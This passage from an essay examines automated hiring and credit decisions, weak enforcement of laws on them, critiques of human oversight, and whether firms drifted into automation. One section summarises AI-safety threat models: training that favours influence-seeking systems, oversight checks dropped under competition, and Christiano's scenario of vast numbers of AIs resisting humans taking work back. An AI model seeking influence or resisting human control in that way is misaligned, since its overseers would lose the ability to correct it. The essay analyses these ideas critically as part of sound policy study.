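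*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough influence to put the tool out of scope. Outsiders can't tell which employers broke the law, so they can't measure compliance.

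Enforcement was weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right agency.

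European courts and regulators have imposed some penalties, though they are small for large companies. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying with the appeal court's order to explain why it had closed two drivers' accounts. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated credit card refusals properly. In both cases people had asked for an explanation. Firms that never tell people about an automated decision are harder to catch, and the ICO found that many British employers didn't realise they were making such decisions.

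Colorado's law hasn't yet been tested, and enforcement may be slow to start. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has challenged the law in federal court. Under a court order, xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to file a motion, and the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). People can't sue under the act itself. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

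The attorney general has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and when the duties begin. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but employers do need time to work out which of their tools produce scores and how their managers use them.

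### Green's objection to human oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that many such rules do harm even when organisations comply. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggested that people mostly can't. Green argues that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who checks the output. He thinks it also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, since the person who signed off the decision is the obvious one to blame.

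The first step of this argument is well supported for reviewers who have little time and no information beyond the system's output. It is weaker for people who had information the model lacked, such as the suppliers who adjusted credit lines. The claim that oversight rules lead to the adoption of worse systems is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without those rules. Blame also doesn't always fall on the reviewer. For example, the public inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme strongly criticised ministers and senior officials.

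Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it. Private employers have no equivalent public approval process, but a regulator could still require the evidence. For example, it could ask a lender to plant known errors in loan files and report how many its underwriters catch. Colorado's rules go part of the way, requiring an employer to prove that a manager had time and authority, but not that her involvement improved the decisions.

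The main reply is that people do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a person can play in an automated system, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility for the outcome. A reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy may still help someone who has new evidence and needs a person to consider it. Nick van Terheyden won his appeal against Cigna only when a reviewer read his medical record.

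The argument for requiring a human decision so that someone is responsible depends on who that person is. A recruiter who clears 200 files a day didn't choose the system and can't afford to compensate anyone, so making her answerable does little for a rejected applicant. It makes more sense to hold the firm liable, or the executive who approved the system, as Britain's Senior Managers Regime does for banks. The version of Colorado's bill that the senate passed in May similarly provided that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim, and it voided contracts that shift a developer's or employer's own liability for discrimination to the other.

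Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that release a firm from its duties once a person takes part. Under Article 22, an applicant rejected by software alone can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. If a recruiter spends two minutes on the file and a court accepts that as meaningful human involvement, the applicant loses those rights, even if the recruiter would have agreed with almost anything the software recommended.

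## Whether anyone chose to hand these decisions over

The claim that nobody chose to let software make these decisions can mean that the firm never decided to, that the people affected never agreed, or that society never debated it. These are separate claims. For example, if a lender's board votes to automatically refuse every applicant with a low score, the firm has decided, but the applicants have agreed only to fill in a form.

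The claim about consent is mostly true. Applicants and borrowers rarely choose how a firm assesses them, and the Philippine applicants who could choose between an AI interviewer and a recruiter were an exception. A driver who accepts a platform's terms has legally agreed to them, but had to do so to get the work. But borrowers never agreed to have a loan officer judge their character either, so the lack of consent isn't unique to software.

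Legislatures have debated automated decisions for decades. France's data protection law of 1978 barred companies and officials from judging someone's behaviour solely by an automated profile. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, which later became Article 22 of the GDPR, and the British Parliament deliberately loosened its version in 2025. But these laws deal with one decision at a time. A legislature can regulate automated refusals of credit without considering what happens when employers, lenders and platforms all automate at the same time.

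Whether firms themselves decided is harder to settle.

### An argument in four premises

The argument that firms drifted into automation has four premises.

1. Each step towards automation is small and makes sense to the people who take it.
2. Together, the steps transfer effective control from people to software.
3. Nobody with the authority to approve or stop the transfer considered it as a whole.
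4. Going back is costly.

If the first three are true, the transfer happened without anyone choosing it. How hard it is to go back matters because a firm that knew it could easily return to human judgement would be choosing the software every day it kept using it. The result could still be good, since a bank could drift into using a tool that rates borrowers better than its staff did.

### How a spreadsheet tool could come to rate borrowers

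Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lawyers who advise banks, describes how a bank might drift into using AI for underwriting. The bank buys a tool to help with "spreading", which means copying figures from a company's financial statements into the bank's standard format. The tool starts to flag how close the company is to breaching its covenants, which are loan conditions such as a limit on total debt. Then it drafts parts of the credit memo, in which staff explain why the bank should lend. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with its output. The tool is now part of the underwriting, but nobody has updated the credit policy, the bank's inventory of models or its programme for testing them.

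This scenario is a lawyer's hypothetical, and the article gives no estimate of how often such things happen. It fits the first premise well, since every step would save somebody time.

If a bank's credit ratings shift after it adopts an automated tool, whether the shift involves a loss of control depends on why the ratings moved. If the tool detects a fall in earnings that analysts used to miss, the ratings should change, and the credit officers may still be judging for themselves. The bank could find out by hiding the tool's output on a random tenth of files and comparing the officers' ratings on those files with their ratings on the rest.

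A manager who looks at one step at a time could easily miss the overall effect. Suppose the tool performs five tasks on each loan file, and analysts redo each task on 80% of files. If they choose the files independently for each task, they redo all five tasks on only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of files, but if they always choose the same files, they redo all five on 80%. Nobody could tell which figure applies without looking at the whole process.

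The article, subtitled "Nobody Decided to Put AI on the Credit Committee", notes that the decision to adopt a tool usually happens elsewhere in the bank, often before anyone asks the lawyers. In its scenario, somebody decided to buy the tool, but nobody decided that it should influence ratings. That is a real gap but a poor excuse, because a bank is responsible for knowing how its staff use what it buys. Legal 500 suggests questions that would expose the problem, such as who owns the tool internally, whether anyone has validated it and whether the bank tracks overrides.

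Some banks have chosen not to let AI make the final judgement. Accounting advisers interviewed for Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) describe banks using AI to refresh borrowers' credit scores and update the value of collateral, but not to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. According to Thomson Reuters, this is because a bank must be able to explain that amount to regulators and auditors. These banks are a counterexample to the idea that automating one step naturally leads to automating the next. However, the advisers' account can't show how often the person who signs off an estimate questions the figures that AI prepared.

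### What firms know about their own systems

A real lender came close to the scenario. *Beware the gap* (2024), a review by ASIC, Australia's financial conduct regulator, covers 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms. The lender, one of these firms, used an AI model to predict whether borrowers would default. The model's score was one input into credit decisions and could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. The lender had no overall strategy explaining why it used AI, no policies for designing or overseeing it, and no risk rating for any of its ten AI uses.

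About ten months after the model went live, an internal report reached a senior committee. It said that the lender had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the outside platform it used, that critical documentation was missing, and that nobody could explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. The lender kept using the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one it could explain.

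People with authority therefore judged this model only after it had been scoring applicants for most of a year. The lender still planned to expand its use of AI because it feared being "left behind" by competitors.

ASIC found that AI generally assisted human decisions instead of replacing them, and that governance lagged behind AI use at only two of the 23 firms. This is fairly strong evidence against a general drift up to December 2023, when the data end. But 57% of the uses were less than two years old or still in development, and only ten firms had policies that mentioned telling customers about AI.

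APRA, the Australian regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025. All of them were using AI, and their checks on it were not keeping pace. Their boards were interested in AI but relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without properly examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step-change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026). The boards' interest counts against the claim that nobody in authority looked. But a board that depends on a vendor's slides is unlikely to learn that a tool for copying figures now affects credit ratings, and the vendor may not know either.

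The best evidence that firms can automate decisions without realising it comes from the ICO's work with British employers. This evidence is ambiguous, because "automated decision" is a legal category, and an employer might know what its software did but be wrong about how the law classifies it.

There is little evidence on AI use that firms haven't recorded. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, raises the question of whether banks have an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts, but contains no figures. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, Gillespie and colleagues found that over half of employees who used AI at work had hidden their use of it. Most of this hidden use was probably ordinary writing and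 research, and the survey doesn't show how many people hid AI's part in a decision about a worker or borrower.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of how often a tool bought for one purpose ends up shaping decisions it was never approved for, which is the evidence the argument most needs. A regulator could conduct one by comparing the original approval for each of a firm's tools with what staff now use it for.

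### From Wiener to gradual disempowerment

Long before modern AI, writers worried that people would gradually lose control of machines. They have disagreed about how much competition contributes to this.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people can lose effective control of a machine even if they could eventually understand it, because it may finish acting before they work out what it is doing. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading is a good example. Wiener wrote separately about competition in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he compared automatic machines to slave labour and warned that human workers would have to compete with them on those terms. That warning was more about wages than about firms racing to supervise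 their machines less.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "technological drift", in which people adopt many technologies for narrow reasons and the technologies interact in ways nobody intended. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. An example would be an employer that began by wanting good colleagues and ended up wanting high test scores. Winner gave more weight to dependence than to competition, arguing that once a society relies on a large technical system, it has to keep meeting that system's requirements.

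In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) raises a similar concern about goals. He argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing what people can measure than what they want. For example, it could more easily reduce the number of reported crimes than crime itself. He expects people to correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to do so. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Leaders may keep their formal authority but find that their orders have no effect.

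In this account, a country can't solve the problem by slowing down alone, because it would fall behind its competitors economically and militarily. Training AI systems can also resemble a competitive market, as it may favour systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well. The concern about measurable goals already applies to hiring, where a model can learn who stays in a job more easily than who does it well. Influence-seeking is a concern for systems more capable than a credit scorecard.

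Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition drives the whole process. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he tells a hypothetical story in which people check an AI's outputs carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies remove the checks to save money. Companies that resist lose out to those that don't.

A long period without corrections is weaker evidence that an automated system is accurate if its reviewers miss errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 cases and finds no errors. If she catches every error, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. If she catches only one error in five, the same record is compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%. A company might therefore remove a human check because it found no errors, when the check was failing to catch them.

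*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes closest to the four-premise argument. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Nobody wants to surrender authority, but a firm that keeps human managers falls behind. People then lose the skills needed to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes as impractical as switching off the power grid. Competition both drives each step and keeps firms from reversing it. This short passage, in a paper mainly about national security, asserts these mechanisms without testing them.

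*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. If AI replaces that work, institutions will have less reason to look after people's interests. Firms face pressure to replace people because those that insist on strict human oversight may be unable to compete. Neither firms nor workers want to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people speeds up the replacement. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for society to change course.

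Kulveit and colleagues concede that people have so far delegated only a small share of choices, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual humans still guide most economic activity. Their argument is therefore mainly a forecast. It is compatible with heavy automation in particular markets, such as the small loans that Upstart arranges, but they don't claim that people have already lost control of the economy.

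Firms may not need competition to take these steps. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that simple cost-benefit analysis could lead institutions to rely on AI decision-makers without any individual intending harm. In the earlier lending example, a manual review cost the lender about $55 and earned it about $31 on average, because one review in five corrected a wrong refusal. Suppose each wrongly refused borrower also loses $200 by having to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The review is then worth another $40 on average to borrowers, or about $71 in total. That is more than it costs, but the lender still saves about $24 by skipping it.

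Even a lender with no rivals would want to save that $24 by skipping the review. Competition makes the saving harder to refuse, because rivals that take it can offer cheaper loans.

### Whether firms can go back

Most arguments that automation is hard to reverse rely on the idea that people lose their skills, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge studied industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the process and take over when it failed. Operators who only monitor get little practice, so they are least prepared when the plant is hardest to run. As automation improves, failures become rarer and the company has to spend more on training to keep its operators ready.

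Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the process by running it by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience. An underwriter who spent ten years reading loan files before her bank bought a scoring system can often tell when a score looks wrong, but someone who joins afterwards may never learn to.

Researchers have measured skill loss in other occupations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. These mental skills seem closer than hand-flying to what an underwriter or recruiter would lose.

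Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

No comparable study seems to exist for recruiters, underwriters, traders or managers. The nearest is in accounting. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes a company that stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Its accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work and had to relearn it. The researchers relied on interviews and didn't test anyone's skills, but the case suggests that people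 can recover a lost skill with some effort.

People can also learn from software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer support staff who received suggested replies from an AI tool. When the tool went down, staff who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, which suggests that they had learned from it. How much people learn probably depends largely on whether a tool shows them how to do the job or just gives them the answer.

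Some lost skills may not be worth much. If a scorecard predicts default better than any underwriter, underwriters don't need to be able to reproduce its scores, but the bank still needs someone who can tell when the scorecard has stopped working and make tolerable decisions until the bank fixes it. The bank could check for these skills by asking its underwriters once a year to judge a sample of old applications without the scores, then comparing their predictions with what happened.

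AI may also reduce the supply of future experts. Sisodia argues that AI assistance can weaken apprenticeship if junior staff produce better work without becoming more skilled. He cites payroll research in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. The figure isn't specific to finance, and AI may not account for all of it. But if banks stop hiring juniors to work through company accounts, they will eventually have fewer senior staff who can recognise misleading ones.

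A firm with many skilled people might still have too few to take over from its model. By dotData's estimate of an underwriter's monthly workload, it would take about 1,600 to 2,400 underwriters to review by hand the loans that Upstart arranged in the third quarter, and more to review the applicants the models turned down. The workload estimate is for car loans, and small personal loans may be quicker to check. But no lender could hire and train that many people in a few weeks if its model failed.

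Firms do reverse particular systems. The Australian lender dropped its unexplainable model, and HireVue announced in 2021 that it had removed facial analysis from its video assessments, but both companies replaced software with other software. The New York Stock Exchange did bring people back when it partly reopened its trading floor in 2020, but they had been away for only about two months, too short a time to lose their skills. These cases show that changing a model is feasible, but not how hard it would be to return a decision to people after ten years of automation.

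In the most pessimistic view, which Christiano imagined on the podcast AXRP (2021), people delegate work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Most of these AIs wouldn't want humans to take the work back, and the system would be so much more powerful than humans that it could stop them. That is a reason to worry about future delegation on that scale. The obstacles to taking decisions back from today's hiring software or credit models are money, time and training, and a firm could pay for the change if it thought it worthwhile.

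### The case that people did choose

Many firms automated decisions because they wanted less human judgement. American lenders openly promoted automated underwriting in the 1990s. Cigna calculated how much it would save by extending PxDx to another test. The large car lender described earlier gave half its applications to a new system in a single step. Ride-hailing platforms often had no gradual handover, because their founders designed the software to do the managing from the beginning.

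In these cases, people with authority chose automation knowing it would reduce discretion. Calling the result drift would be inaccurate and would excuse them too easily. An executive who approved a system to save money shouldn't be able to claim later that nobody decided to adopt it.

Firms' governance of AI is weaker evidence that they deliberately handed these decisions over. Most managers in the OECD's survey reported some safeguard, but a firm can have an AI policy and not know that a tool is being used for something new.

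In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reply. They expect AI to spread through important decisions over decades, as electricity spread through factories, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. In earlier research, they and their colleagues compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A widely used American tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

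Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control requires a person to approve every decision. They concede that such a person would either rubber-stamp the decisions or make the firm uncompetitive. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and automatic halts. They predict that the market will favour firms that use these controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, did better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records or laxer cultures.

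This is persuasive for trading. A bad trade costs the firm money within minutes, exchanges introduced new automatic halts after the 2010 flash crash, and firms have been slow to let advanced AI make trades.

This argument is much less persuasive for hiring. Everyone can see whose self-driving car hit someone, but an employer never finds out that a model wrongly rejected a good applicant, and the applicant usually can't prove it. Market pressure therefore does little to discourage such mistakes. Control can also pass to software long before advanced AI arrives, however slowly complex methods spread, because a lender can refuse everyone below a cut-off using a formula from the 1950s.

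*AI as Normal Technology* has a better answer to the problem of costs that fall on other people, which is to make companies bear those costs through regulation. Such regulation ended the races to cut safety that had been common in industries from meatpacking to aviation. The lender that saved $24 by skipping a review would change its mind if each wrong refusal cost it more than $120 in compensation or penalties. But somebody would first have to discover the wrong refusals, probably through random checks.

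The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. That's true, and the four-premise argument already assumes slow change. But slow change gives firms and regulators more chances to notice what is happening, and if they notice and carry on, it is harder to say that nobody chose.

It is also unclear how much choosing is reasonable to expect. Nobody approved the move from paper files to computers as a whole, and few people think that made it illegitimate. Anyone who makes the drift argument has to explain why automating these decisions is different. The best explanation is probably that they determine who gets work and credit, which is why legislators have given automated ones special treatment since the 1970s.

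### Systems in which nobody is answerable

Dan Davies, a writer and former bank analyst, gives an account between drift and deliberate choice. *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes "accountability sinks", in which a rule or procedure makes the decision. The employee who delivers it can't change it, and whoever wrote the rule never meets the person affected. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, whatever their formal authority.

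One of the book's examples is from 1999, when staff of the airline KLM at Schiphol airport put 440 ground squirrels through an industrial shredder. The animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a Dutch government order to destroy them, and the people who issued the order had written a general rule for undocumented animals. Probably no one who had to make the decision personally would have chosen that outcome.

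In Davies's account, an organisation can hand over decisions without intending any particular result. Managers need procedures because they can't consider every case themselves, and procedures also protect staff from blame. An employer might choose hiring software partly so that no recruiter has to defend a rejection. The handover is deliberate in that someone chose the procedure, but nobody chose to reject the particular applicant, and nobody is in a position to reconsider.

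The disputes described earlier fit this pattern. Workday and SCHUFA both said their customers made the decisions, although a recruiter may never have opened the application and the lender couldn't explain the score.

Davies argues mainly from cases, so the book shows that accountability sinks exist but not how common they are. They also don't require software, since a paper rule book can create one. Software may even make it easier to identify who is accountable, because it can record who set a cut-off, when, and how many people it excluded. The British regulators could reconstruct Citigroup's mistaken sale in detail, which would have been hard if traders had been shouting orders on a floor.

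Those records help only if the law or the firm makes someone responsible for what is in them. A bank could name one executive for each tool that affects lending and require her approval before staff use it for something new. In the corporate-lending scenario, she would have had to decide whether a tool bought to copy figures should influence risk ratings. She might still have said yes, but the bank would have made a decision, and she would have had to defend it.
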